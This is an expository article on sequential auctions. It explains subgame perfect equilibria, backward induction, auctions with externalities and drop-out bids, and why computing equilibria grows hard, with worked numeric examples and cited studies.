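# Sequential auctions: why subgame perfect equilibria are hard to compute and sensitive to valuations, and how a bidder can bid without them

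## Sequential auctions and subgame perfect equilibrium

A sequential auction sells several items one after another, each in its own single-item auction, and the bidders learn how each auction ended before the next one starts. Auction houses sell paintings and wine this way. *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (Narayan, Prebet and Vetta, 2019) cites studies of sequential auctions for fish, flowers, fur, lobsters, stamps and wool. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (Kim, Kim and Pal, 2026) uses data on used-car auctions from Korean wholesale markets and from Cars and Bids, an online auction site.

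Licences and leases are sometimes sold this way too, for much larger sums. In November 1981 the auction house Sotheby's sold seven identical leases, one at a time, for transponders on a satellite owned by the American company RCA. Transponders are the devices that relay a television signal. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding, II*, report that the first lease sold for 14.4 million dollars and that each of the next five sold for less than the one before, down to 10.7 million for the sixth. The seventh sold for 11.2 million. Two months later the US communications regulator threw out the result because it considered selling identical leases at different prices discriminatory.

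In 2000 the Turkish government sold two mobile-phone licences in sequence and set the reserve price of the second, the least it would accept, equal to the winning price of the first. One firm then bid far more for the first licence than it could have been worth with a rival operating the second. According to Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, the firm had worked out that nobody would match that price for the second licence. Nobody did, so the second licence went unsold and the firm had one fewer competitor. Emek (2001), in *The Role of Auction Design in Awarding Spectrum Concessions*, identifies the winner as a consortium of Is Bankasi and Telecom Italia but is less sure about the motive, allowing that the consortium may simply have overestimated the licence's value.

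The Turkish reserve rule was unusual, but a bid on one item affects the rest of the sale even under ordinary rules, because the winner may want less later and the losers may bid more aggressively. This makes bids hard to interpret. As Kim and colleagues point out, a bidder who stops early may have a low value for the item, or may value it highly and prefer to wait for the next one.

### The rules of a round

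Most of the theory assumes sealed bids. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In the saleroom format, the price climbs until one bidder remains. This is close to a second-price auction, since the winner pays roughly the price at which the last rival dropped out.

*Art Auctions* (Graddy and Ashenfelter, 2019) describes two features of real auctions that the basic model leaves out. Secret reserve prices leave about a third of Impressionist paintings unsold in a normal period, and a rule lets the winner of the first of several identical lots take the others at the same price.

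The standard advice for a single second-price auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Weber's *The RCA Transponder-Lease Auction* gives the argument for bidders who know their own values. Bidding less does not lower the price you pay when you win, because somebody else's bid sets that price, but it may lose you an item you would have bought at a profit. Bidding more changes the result only when it beats a rival who also bid above your value, and then you win at a loss. The argument does not depend on what the rivals know or how clever they are. In a sequence of second-price auctions, the advice still holds for the last item but can fail badly for earlier ones.

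The rules must also specify what bidders learn between rounds. Milgrom and Weber study one version in which the losers learn only that they lost, and another in which the seller also announces the winning price. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011), in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, assume that all the bids, or at least the winner's name and the price, become public after each round, as is usual when bidders know each other's values.

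### What the items are worth

When several items are for sale, a bidder's valuation has to give an amount for every set of items, because the worth of a pair need not be the sum of its parts. The marginal value of an item is what it adds to the value of the items the bidder already holds. Suppose that a bidder values item A alone at 5 and item B alone at 3. These are three possible valuations of the pair:

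| Type of valuation | A alone | B alone | A and B together | Marginal value of B to a holder of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Unit-demand | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Submodular | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Under an additive valuation, a set of items is worth the sum of their individual values, as it might be for a dealer with a separate customer waiting for each item. A unit-demand bidder, such as a cable company that needs only one transponder, gets value only from the best single item it holds. A valuation is submodular when the marginal value of an item never rises as the bidder's holdings grow. Additive and unit-demand valuations are both submodular, and this bidder's valuation is submodular whenever the pair is worth from 5 to 8. If the two items were a matching pair of candlesticks worth 10 together, B would be worth 3 alone but would add 5 for a bidder who already held A,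 so the valuation would not be submodular.

At the end of the sale a bidder's profit is the value of the set they have won minus everything they have paid.

### The sale as a game

A model of a sequential auction can assume complete information, where every bidder knows every valuation, or private values, where each bidder knows only their own and a theory of equilibrium must also include beliefs about rivals. Bidders in most real sales lack complete information, but the theory starts with it for a good reason. Narayan and colleagues argue that assuming it removes every effect of missing information, so any strange feature left in the outcome must come from selling the items in sequence. Huang, Devanur and Malec (2012), in *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders*, defend it more modestly as a benchmark for more realistic settings.

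With complete information, the sale is an extensive-form game, a game played in stages that one can draw as a tree. The root is the start of the sale. Each branch is one possible combination of bids in that round, and each later point is a history, a full record of the bids so far. The tips are the finished sales, each with a profit for every bidder.

A strategy in this game specifies the bidder's bid on each item for every possible history of earlier play, including histories that the bidder's own plan would never produce. To know whether a different bid on the first item would be more profitable, a bidder has to know how the rivals would respond to it on the second. The rivals' strategies must therefore include those responses, even if nobody ever makes the different bid.

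A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each bidder, from which no bidder can gain by switching alone. This is too weak for games in stages, because it tests the strategies only along the path that play actually follows. A subgame is what remains of the auction after a given history, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Let s be a bidder's strategy, r the rivals' strategies, and Uₕ(s, r) the bidder's profit when play starts from history h. The condition is that Uₕ(s, r) ≥ Uₕ(s′, r) for every bidder, history h and alternative strategy s′. Huang and colleagues explain that, whatever has already happened, each player acts rationally in what remains, so nobody can rely on a threat they would not want to carry out.

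Subgame perfection can be checked one round at a time, without testing every alternative strategy after every history. This follows from a result known as Kuhn's theorem, which Paes Leme and colleagues use. After each history, with everyone's later bidding held fixed, the bids in the current round must form a Nash equilibrium of that single round, given the later profits each result would lead to. This justifies backward induction, which solves the last round first, for every way the earlier rounds could have gone, and then moves back to the round before.

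### Two items and two bidders

Paes Leme and colleagues give a small example that shows the method and a surprising result. Two bidders compete for two items, sold one at a time in first-price auctions. Bidder 1 has an additive valuation of 5 for each item, so 10 for both. Bidder 2 is unit-demand and values either item, or both together, at 4. A winner would always prefer to have bid slightly less, so the model lets a bidder bid "just above" a number and pay, in effect, that number.

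Start with the second item. There are two cases, depending on who won the first.

If bidder 1 won the first item, bidder 2 still has nothing and will pay up to 4 for the second, while bidder 1 will pay up to 5. Bidder 1 wins at a price of 4 and makes a profit of 1 on the round.

If bidder 2 won the first item, a second adds no value for bidder 2, so bidder 2 bids zero. Bidder 1 wins the second item for free and makes a profit of 5.

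Bidding for the first item comes next. The table gives each bidder's profit from the whole sale, before subtracting the winner's payment for that item.

| Winner of the first item | Price of the second item | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Bidder 1 values the first item at 5, but winning it is worth only 6 − 5 = 1 more than losing it, because if bidder 1 wins, bidder 2 will still compete for the second item and push up its price. Winning the first item is worth 4 to bidder 2. So bidder 1 bids no more than 1, and bidder 2 wins the first item at a price of 1. Bidder 1 then gets the second item for free. Bidder 1 ends with a profit of 5, bidder 2 with 4 − 1 = 3, and the seller with 1.

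If bidder 1 instead treats each item as a separate sale, bidder 1 outbids bidder 2 twice, pays 4 each time, and ends with a profit of 10 − 8 = 2. Holding back on the first item more than doubles that profit, to 5. The standard advice for a single second-price auction, to bid one's true value, therefore fails in a sequence. Under second-price rules, bidding 5 on the first item would also leave bidder 1 with 2 instead of 5. The seller is better off if bidder 1 is short-sighted, because the seller then collects 8 instead of 1.

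Economists judge an outcome by its welfare, the total value of the items to the bidders who win them. Prices don't affect welfare, because the seller receives whatever a bidder pays. In this equilibrium, bidder 2 wins the first item, worth 4 to bidder 2, and bidder 1 wins the second, worth 5 to bidder 1, so welfare is 9. Giving both items to bidder 1 would raise it to 10. Bidder 2 wins the first item even though everyone knows that bidder 1 values it more.

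A Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect can give a different answer. Suppose bidder 2 plans to bid 20 on the second item after losing the first, and nothing after winning it. Bidder 1 then earns 5 by winning the first item for free, and also earns 5 by losing it and winning the second. It therefore has no reason to pay for the first item, and bidder 2 gets it at a price of zero instead of 1. Neither bidder can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because if bidder 1 did win the first item, bidder 2 would not want to follow its plan and pay 20 for an item worth 4 to it. Play never reaches that subgame, but subgame perfection requires the plan to be optimal there too.

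Subgame perfection does not rule out every implausible equilibrium. Huang and colleagues point out that even a single first-price auction has too many equilibria. If the weaker bidder bids an amount between the two bidders' values and the stronger bidder bids just above it, neither gains by changing their bid, even though the weaker bidder is offering more than the item is worth to them. Similarly, in the first round here, bidder 1 could bid 3 and lose to a bid just above 3, with nothing to gain by bidding differently. Bidder 2 would still win, but would pay about 3 instead of 1. Winning is worth only 1 to bidder 1, so bidding 3 is harmless only if bidder 1 is certain to lose. Theorists usually exclude such equilibria, which leaves the price of 1.

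With two items and two bidders, finding the equilibrium meant solving three one-round auctions, and bidder 1 had to know that bidder 2 valued an item at 4 and wanted only one. With three or more bidders, the gain from winning an item also depends on which rival would otherwise get it, so the general recursion has to keep track of that. In *Risk-Free Bidding in Complement-Free Combinatorial Auctions*, Narayan, Rayaprolu and Vetta (2021) doubt that the method is much use to an actual bidder. They argue that the equilibrium is generally hard to compute, that small changes in the payoffs can change it a great deal, and that the other bidders are extremely unlikely to be playing their part in it.

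## Working out equilibrium bids from the last item backwards

When two bidders compete for identical items, their bids need to depend only on how many items each has won so far. They can't recover what they have already paid, and it makes no difference which items a bidder holds. *Sequential Auctions of Endogenously Valued Objects* (Gale and Stegeman, 2001) analysed this case for two well-informed buyers, and later work on equilibrium bids builds on its model.

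### Two bidders and identical items

The state of the sale is a pair (x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of items that bidders 1 and 2 have won. Bidder i's payoff at that state, Πᵢ(x₁, x₂), is the value of everything bidder i will hold at the end minus the payments bidder i still has to make. After the last item is sold, no payments remain, so the payoff is the value of the items bidder i holds.

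At any earlier state, the next item takes the sale to (x₁ + 1, x₂) if bidder 1 wins it and to (x₁, x₂ + 1) if bidder 2 does. Each bidder's willingness to pay, d, is the payoff from winning now minus the payoff from losing now:

d₁ = Π₁(x₁ + 1, x₂) − Π₁(x₁, x₂ + 1)

d₂ = Π₂(x₁, x₂ + 1) − Π₂(x₁ + 1, x₂)

In a second-price round each bidder bids exactly this amount, so the bidder with the larger d wins and pays the other's. If that is bidder 1, the payoffs at the state are

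Π₁(x₁, x₂) = Π₁(x₁ + 1, x₂) − d₂

Π₂(x₁, x₂) = Π₂(x₁ + 1, x₂)

If d₂ is larger, the roles swap. We start from the states where all items are sold and apply these formulas one round at a time, back to (0, 0), to get the payoffs and bids at every state.

Narayan and colleagues illustrate the method with two items in their work on declining prices. Bidder 1 values a first item at 10 and a second at 8, while bidder 2 values a first item at 6 and a second at 3. The sale can end with bidder 1 holding both items (payoffs of 18 and 0), each bidder holding one (10 and 6), or bidder 2 holding both (0 and 9). The table shows the calculation backwards from these payoffs.

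| Items held by bidders 1 and 2 | Bidder 1 would pay | Bidder 2 would pay | Result | Payoffs of bidders 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 6 − 0 = 6 | Bidder 1 wins at 6 | 12 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 9 − 6 = 3 | Bidder 1 wins at 3 | 7 and 6 |
| 0 and 0 | 12 − 7 = 5 | 6 − 0 = 6 | Bidder 2 wins at 5 | 7 and 1 |

In equilibrium, bidder 2 wins the first item at 5 and bidder 1 wins the second at 3. Bidder 1's profit is 7 and bidder 2's is 1.

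Bidder 1 values the first item at 10 but bids only 5 for it. In *Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions with No Overbidding*, Ahunbay, Lucier and Vetta (2020) write the bid as the marginal value of the item, plus the bidder's future profit after winning, minus the future profit after losing. If bidder 1 wins the first item, the second costs 6 and brings a profit of 2. If bidder 1 loses it, the second costs 3 and brings a profit of 7. The bid is therefore 10 + 2 − 7 = 5. Bidder 2 makes no profit on the second item either way, so it bids its full value of 6.

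Future profits can also push a bid above the item's marginal value, as in this three-item version of an example from Ahunbay and colleagues. Bidder 1 values each item at 100. Bidder 2 values the first two it wins at 99 each and a third at nothing. If bidder 1 wins either of the first two items, bidder 2 will still want one in every later round, and bidder 1 will have to pay 99 for each one. If bidder 1 lets bidder 2 have the first two, the third is free and bidder 1 makes 100. Bidder 1 therefore bids only 2 for the first item and 1 for the second. Bidder 2 will make 98 on the second item if it wins the first, and nothing if it loses the first. So bidder 2 is willing to pay 99 + 98 = 197 for a first item worth 99, but pays only 2.

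### When the equilibrium is unique

The recursion assumes that both bidders bid their willingness to pay, but other bids can also form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Theorists commonly exclude these by iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the rivals do, and better in at least one case. Deleting such strategies leaves the rivals with fewer options, which can make more strategies dominated, so theorists repeat the process until none are left to delete.

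In the last round of a two-bidder, second-price sale, bidding the item's marginal value weakly dominates every other bid, as in a single second-price auction. Once we delete the dominated bids, both bidders know how the last round will go from every state. The round before it is then an ordinary second-price auction in which winning is worth d₁ to one bidder and d₂ to the other, so they bid d₁ and d₂. Repeating this argument gives the bids in each earlier round, back to the first.

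According to Gale and Stegeman's theorem, as Narayan and colleagues state it, exactly one equilibrium of a two-bidder, second-price sequential auction survives this process, and its prices never rise from one item to the next. This holds whatever values the two bidders put on one, two or more items. The equilibrium is unique in the sense that only one set of payoffs is possible at each state. If both bidders would pay the same amount for an item, the tie-breaking rule decides who gets it, but neither bidder cares, because the winner pays the full amount it was willing to pay and so ends up with the same payoff as if it had lost.

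The theorem also holds for first-price rounds if bids have a minimum increment. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, proved a matching result for a single first-price auction between two bidders. In every Nash equilibrium, the bidder willing to pay more wins and pays at least as much as the other was willing to pay. In the only equilibrium without weakly dominated bids, the price is the most the loser was willing to pay.

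Uniqueness can fail if bidders refuse to bid above marginal value. Ahunbay and colleagues consider that refusal realistic, since bidding 197 for an item worth 99 is very risky if the rival does not behave as expected. In their example, two bidders compete for four items, and each values the first three items it wins at 1 apiece and a fourth at nothing. Winning the first item raises a bidder's later profit from 1 to 2. Without a limit on bids, both bid 2 for the first item, and both end with a profit of 1 whoever wins. With bids capped at 1, the winner of the first item ends with 2 and the loser with 1, so their profits depend on the tie-breaking rule.

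### Three or more bidders

With a third bidder in the sale, a bidder's payoff from losing depends on who wins. Take two identical items and three bidders who want one each, where bidders 1, 2 and 3 value an item at 10, 8 and 3. If bidder 2 wins the first item, only bidder 3 is left to compete with bidder 1 for the second, and bidder 1 buys it at 3 for a profit of 7. If bidder 3 wins the first item, bidder 1 has to outbid bidder 2 for the second and pays 8, for a profit of 2. Bidder 1 would therefore pay up to 10 − 7 = 3 for the first item if bidder 2 would otherwise win it, and up to 10 − 2 = 8 if bidder 3 would.

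A single-item auction in which a loser's payoff depends on who wins is an auction with externalities. In such an auction bidder i has a payoff vᵢᵢ from winning, before paying the price, and a separate payoff vᵢⱼ for the case where bidder j wins. The most that bidder i would pay to beat bidder j is

wᵢⱼ = vᵢᵢ − vᵢⱼ

Jehiel and Moldovanu, who wrote one of the two articles that introduced the model, had other applications in mind. They describe the fight over the mineral-water company Perrier between the French food group BSN and the Italian Agnelli family's group. BSN proposed a deal that would give Perrier to Nestlé, a powerful competitor, reportedly because BSN's boss feared the Agnellis more. In a sequential auction, the payoffs vᵢⱼ come from the later rounds, which backward induction has already solved. With only two bidders, each has a single rival, so wᵢⱼ equals the willingness to pay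 d.

To find equilibrium bids in a round with externalities, Paes Leme and colleagues use an imaginary ascending auction in which the price rises from zero. Bidder i stays in as long as some remaining rival j is worth beating at the current price p, meaning wᵢⱼ > p. When no such rival is left, bidder i drops out, and the current price is its drop-out bid. The last remaining bidder wins at a price just above the drop-out bid of the last rival to leave.

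In the example with values of 10, 8 and 3, bidder 3 drops out at 3. Bidders 1 and 2 would each pay up to 8 to beat bidder 3, but only 3 to beat each other, because the loser can then buy the second item at 3. Both want to leave as soon as bidder 3 does, so one of them wins the first item at 3 and the other buys the second at the same price.

Narayan and colleagues give an example with four bidders in which the amounts differ more. The table lists the bidders in the order they leave.

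| Bidder | What it would pay to beat its rivals | Why it leaves | Drop-out bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 18 to beat anyone | At 18 no rival is worth beating | 18 |
| 4 | 35 to beat bidder 1, at most 23 to beat bidder 2 or 3 | Bidder 1 has already gone | 23 |
| 2 | 31 to beat bidder 3, at least 74 to beat bidder 1 or 4 | Only bidder 3 is left | 31 |
| 3 | 33 to beat bidder 2, at most 12 to beat bidder 1 or 4 | It is the last one in | Just above 31 |

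Bidder 3 wins at a price of 31. Bidder 2 loses even though it would pay at least 74 to beat either of two other rivals, because neither of them is going to win. These bids form a Nash equilibrium. Bidder 2 would gain nothing by paying more than 31 to beat bidder 3, and bidders 1 and 4 would not pay even that much. If bidder 3 lowered its bid, bidder 2 would win, and bidder 3 would pay up to 33 to avoid that.

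One bidder's exit can cause others to leave. In another example, bidder 2 drops out at 24. Bidder 3, who was staying in only to beat bidder 2, leaves at once. Bidder 1, who was staying in only to beat those two, then leaves at the same price, so bidder 4 wins.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that every first-price auction with externalities has a pure equilibrium, in which no bidder chooses a bid at random. The proof follows a bidding war that starts at a price of zero. At any moment, the runner-up's bid sets the price, and the current winner would rather pay that price than lose to the runner-up. If some other bidder would gain by taking the item from the current winner at that price, that bidder becomes the winner and the old winner becomes the runner-up. If the same two bidders have already held the same positions at that price, the price goes up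 by a small step.

No arrangement can come up twice, and the price can never exceed what the bidders would pay, so the bidding war must end. At that point no loser wants to outbid the winner, and the winner does not want to bid less because the runner-up would then get the item. If nobody wants to win the item, even for free, everyone bids zero, which is also an equilibrium.

Jehiel and Moldovanu had already proved that a pure equilibrium exists, but their proof relies on less believable bids. They pick the bidder who would pay the most to beat some particular rival, and that bidder wins at nearly the full amount because the rival bids just below it. In the four-bidder example, the largest such amount is the 97 that bidder 2 would pay to beat either bidder 1 or bidder 4. Bidder 2 would therefore win at about 97 against a rival who bids nearly as much, even though winning is worth at most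 35 to that rival. This is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their own bid, but the rival's bid is weakly dominated.

The result for one round extends to a whole sale. After every possible result of round t, the later rounds have an equilibrium with known payoffs. Those payoffs turn round t into an auction with externalities, which has a pure equilibrium. Paes Leme and colleagues conclude that a sequence of first-price auctions for single items has a subgame perfect equilibrium for any valuations, even when items are worth more together than apart. In the equilibrium they construct, bids depend only on who won the earlier items, not on the prices.

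The proof does not work if the seller offers two items in the same round. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with four bidders and five items, the first two of which are sold together. Given the solutions to the later rounds, winning both of these items is worth about 3 to one bidder, and winning only one is worth almost nothing. For a rival, winning either is worth about 2, and winning both is worth no more. To win both, the first bidder would have to pay about 2 for each, or 4 in total, and would make a loss. But if the rival wins one, it has no reason to bid for the other, and the first bidder could then take both for little more than 2. Whatever the bids are, some bidder wants to change theirs, so no pure equilibrium exists.

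### Which bids survive

With three or more bidders, drop-out bids also mark the limit of what survives the deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Different orders of deletion can leave different bids, so Paes Leme and colleagues count a bid as surviving only if no order of deletion removes it. They proved that in a first-price auction with externalities the surviving bids are exactly those from zero up to the bidder's drop-out bid. (The drop-out bid itself survives only as a limit: a bidder who pays everything that winning is worth gains nothing by winning.)

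Deleting dominated bids removes those above the limit one bidder at a time. The bidder who drops out first would never pay more than its drop-out bid to beat anyone, so its higher bids are dominated. Once those are deleted, the next bidder to drop out no longer risks losing to that rival at a higher price, so its own higher bids become dominated too. The deletion continues to the last bidder.

Any bid below the limit does better than each alternative in at least one case. For a bidder whose drop-out bid is 31, a bid of 20 does better than a bid of 10 if a rival whom the bidder wants to beat bids 15. It does better than a bid of 30 if every rival bids zero, because it wins the item for less.

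This theorem limits the bids but doesn't determine who wins. Jehiel and Moldovanu show why with three bidders who all gain the same amount from winning, say 10. Bidders 1 and 2 each lose 5 if the other wins but only 1 if bidder 3 wins. Bidder 3 loses 3 if either of them wins. So bidders 1 and 2 would pay up to 15 to beat each other and 11 to beat bidder 3, while bidder 3 would pay up to 13 to beat either. In one equilibrium, bidders 1 and 2 bid against each other up to about 15, and whichever of them wins, both end up about 5 worse off than if there had been no sale. In the other, they both bid 11 and bidder 3 wins at just over 11, leaving bidders 1 and 2 each only 1 worse off.

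The drop-out bids are 15, 15 and 13, so both equilibria survive deletion, but the ascending procedure leads to the race, which bidders 1 and 2 both like less than the other equilibrium. Narayan and colleagues call drop-out bids the natural and robust prediction for auctions of this kind. Drop-out bids always exist and give a consistent way to choose, but with three or more bidders they still select one equilibrium among several.

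Ties can also lead to different outcomes. Each bidder's drop-out bid is uniquely determined, but several bidders may want to leave at the final price, and then a tie-breaking rule has to pick the winner. The rule can pick any bidder whom none of the others would still pay that price to beat. Narayan and colleagues describe a five-bidder auction in which all five drop out at 40 and three natural rules give three different winners. In a sequential auction, the choice also affects earlier rounds, because what bidders will pay in those rounds depends partly on who wins the later tie. For one auction with three bidders and eight items, Narayan and colleagues count 12,288 possible tie-breaking rules, which produce ten different sets of payoffs.

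### What goes wrong in second-price rounds

Any equilibrium of a first-price auction with externalities is also an equilibrium of the second-price version, with the same winner and price, but the second-price auction has other equilibria too. In a first-price auction, a rival can take the item from the winner by paying slightly more than the current price. In a second-price auction, the rival would have to pay the winner's own bid, which may be much higher, so a high bid can keep the price low. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that the second-price equilibria that match first-price ones are those in which no other bidder would want the item at the price the winner pays.

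Deleting dominated strategies does not solve the problem, because in a second-price auction it may delete everything. Narayan and colleagues prove this with an auction between three bidders:

| Bidder | To beat bidder 1 | To beat bidder 2 | To beat bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | – |

Bidder 3 would pay at least 5 to beat either rival. In a second-price auction, bidding higher does not raise the price bidder 3 pays for beating a given rival bid, so any bid it makes below 5 is weakly dominated by a bid of 5. Suppose we first delete only bidder 3's bids between 1 and 2 and those above 6. Bidder 1 then knows that any rival bid between 1 and 2 must come from bidder 2, whom bidder 1 does not want to beat at a price above 1. A bid of exactly 1 then dominates all of bidder 1's other bids.

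The deletions could instead begin with bidder 2's bids between 1 and 2, since bidder 2 would pay at least 3 to beat either rival. Any rival bid in that range must then come from bidder 3, whom bidder 1 wants to beat at any price up to 2, so a bid of exactly 2 dominates all of bidder 1's other bids. The first order of deletion leaves bidder 1 with only a bid of 1 and the second with only a bid of 2, so no bid survives both.

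The problem comes from deleting a bid because a higher one dominates it. In a first-price auction, this never happens to a bid that might win, because a higher bid costs more. Narayan and colleagues show that if theorists delete a bid only when a lower bid dominates it, the earlier result holds again, at least for the losers, whose surviving bids run exactly from zero to their drop-out bids. The winner may be indifferent among a range of bids above its own drop-out bid, since they all win at the same price. With this narrower rule, drop-out bids can also serve as the prediction for second-price rounds.

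In *Option Values in Sequential Auctions with Time-Varying Valuations*, Ban and Lavi study second-price rounds in which each bidder wants only one item and a bidder's value can change as the sale goes on. They calculate willingness to pay as an option value. Bidding that amount gives a subgame perfect equilibrium if a consistency condition holds.

### When a bidder would rather lose

Gale and Stegeman proved that in every round of a sale with two bidders, winning the item is worth at least as much as letting the rival have it. With three or more bidders, wᵢⱼ can be negative, which means that bidder i would rather let bidder j have the item than take it for free.

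Paes Leme and colleagues construct a sale in which two bidders each get a payoff of about 1 from winning an early item and about 2 if bidder 3 or bidder 4 wins it. If either of the two wins the item, bidder 4 will later compete with them for the items they want most. Otherwise bidder 4 will go after something else and each of them will get a later item almost free, so they both bid zero on the early item.

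In the eight-item auction from Narayan and colleagues, the bidders have ordinary, decreasing marginal values. Bidder 1 values each of its first four items at 55, a fifth at 30 and a sixth at 20. Bidder 2 values a first item at 32 and a second at 20. Bidder 3 values each of up to four items at 44. Suppose bidder 2 has won the first item. Under one tie-breaking rule, bidder 3's payoff is 131 if it wins the next item, 48 if bidder 1 wins it and 176 if bidder 2 wins it. Bidder 3 would therefore pay up to 83 to beat bidder 1, but beating bidder 2 is worth 131 − 176 = −45 to it.

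To see where the 45 comes from, suppose first that bidder 2 wins. Bidder 2 then has the two items it wants and stops bidding. Six items remain, and bidder 1 does best to let bidder 3 take four of them for nothing and then take the last two, also for nothing, for a profit of 110. Bidder 3 values its four items at 44 each, so its profit is 176.

If bidder 3 wins instead, bidder 2 still wants one more item, which is worth 20 to it. Bidder 1 can now get three items instead of two by winning one early and later outbidding bidder 2 twice at 20. Its profit before paying for the early item would be 165 − 40 = 125. That is 15 more than 110, so bidder 1 will bid 15 in each of the next three rounds. Bidder 3 has to pay 45 to match those bids and get its other three items.

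Bidder 3 would like bidder 2 to win the next item and finish bidding. But bidder 2 can buy its second item for 15 once bidder 3 has finished, so it has no reason to bid more than 15 now.

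## How hard the equilibrium is to compute

Backward induction requires solving a round at every state the sale could reach. With 10 bidders, solving a round means computing 90 amounts wᵢⱼ, one for each ordered pair, and running the imaginary ascending auction, which ends after nine exits. A computer does this almost instantly, so the length of the calculation depends on the number of states.

### Counting the states

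When the items are identical, a state records how many each bidder has won. Treat the unsold items as one more pile, so that every state splits the T items into n + 1 piles. Now lay the items in a row and insert n dividers to mark where one pile ends and the next begins. The row has T + n places, and each way of choosing n of them for the dividers gives a different state. The number of states is therefore

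C(T + n, n) = (T + n)! / (T! n!)

For 3 bidders and 8 items this is (11 × 10 × 9) / 6 = 165.

When the items differ, it matters which ones a bidder holds. In the equilibrium that Paes Leme and colleagues construct, bids depend only on who won the earlier items, so a state is a list of winners. If bids also depended on past prices, the number of possible histories would be unlimited. With n bidders, there are nᵗ possible lists after t sales, and a sale of T items has 1 + n + n² + … + nᵀ states.

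| Bidders | Items | States |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 identical | 165 |
| 3 | 20 identical | 1,771 |
| 10 | 20 identical | 30,045,015 |
| 20 | 20 identical | about 138 billion |
| 3 | 20 distinct | about 5.2 billion |
| 10 | 20 distinct | about 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

With three bidders, going from 20 identical items to 40 multiplies the number of states by only about seven, whereas each extra distinct item triples it. The sale with 10 bidders and 20 identical items has about 20 million states with an item still to sell. Solving it means computing about 1.8 billion amounts wᵢⱼ, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. The sale in the last row is too large to compute.

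The formula often overstates the work, because bidders stop wanting items. In the eight-item auction from Narayan and colleagues, bidders 2 and 3 want only six items between them, so bidder 1 always gets at least two. That leaves at most 15 of the 45 ways the sale could end. Narayan and colleagues solved more than six million randomly generated auctions of identical items, so equilibria of small sales of this kind are not hard to compute.

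### How long a valuation is

Computer scientists judge the amount of work a calculation takes relative to the length of its input. For 20 distinct items, a general valuation lists 1,048,575 amounts, one for every set of items except the empty one, so the input for three bidders has more than three million amounts. Relative to that input, 5.2 billion states is not many, because it is less than the square of the input's length. For n bidders, the number of states grows roughly as the input's length raised to the power log₂ n, which is only about 3.3 for 10 bidders.

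For a small number of bidders, backward induction is already reasonably efficient relative to the size of the input if the input lists each bidder's value for every bundle. Calling the equilibrium hard to compute is therefore meaningful only when valuations have short descriptions, as many do. With 20 items, an additive or unit-demand bidder needs to state only 20 values, and so does a bidder for identical items, who gives a marginal value for each additional item. Three additive bidders can be described with 60 numbers, but their auction still has 5.2 billion states. Additive bidders do turn out to have a shortcut.

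### Time and memory

The standard classes of problems are defined by how the resources a computer needs grow with the input.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. An example is whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a given target.
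- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it. A hard problem is complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including those in NP. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

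Backward induction needs very little memory if the computer erases intermediate results once it has used them. Take the sale with 3 bidders and 20 distinct items. To solve the first round, the computer needs each bidder's payoff for each possible winner. It works out the rest of the sale assuming bidder 1 wins, keeps only the three resulting payoffs, and then does the same for bidders 2 and 3. It solves each later round the same way. At any moment it is working on at most one round at each of the 20 levels and storing at most nine payoffs for each, or 180 numbers in all. It still has to visit all 5.2 billion states.

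By the same reasoning, computing the outcome of a sequential auction is in PSPACE, given a tie-breaking rule and valuations that are easy to evaluate. This holds for the outcome or the next bid, but not for a complete strategy, which gives a bid for every state and may be far too long to write down. For the same reason, Kawase, Yamaguchi and Yokoi (2018), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games*, ask only what the next player will do in their game.

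Subgame perfection can help when the task is to check a proposed equilibrium rather than compute one. In a class of finite games with simultaneous moves and chance events, *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) gives a method that checks a subgame perfect equilibrium in polynomial memory. Checking a Nash equilibrium in the same class takes exponential time in the worst case, even though its definition is less demanding. Each player's strategy in a subgame perfect equilibrium has to be optimal after every history, so a computer can test the histories separately.

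### Turning a formula into a game

Theorists usually prove that a kind of game is PSPACE-hard by starting from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every" is true. Each variable in the formula is either true or false. The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. For example, "for every y there is an x such that x equals y" is true, because x can be chosen to match y, but "there is an x such that for every y, x equals y" is false, because no single x equals both possible values of y.

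A statement whose true-or-false variables are each introduced by "there is" or "for every" is already a game. Each variable belongs to a player, and the players choose true or false in the order in which the variables appear. The "there is" players win if the resulting formula is true, and the "for every" players win if it is false. With best play, the "there is" players win exactly when the original statement is true. To prove that a natural game such as a sequential auction is hard to solve, one must create the same incentives using only its rules, which is the difficult part.

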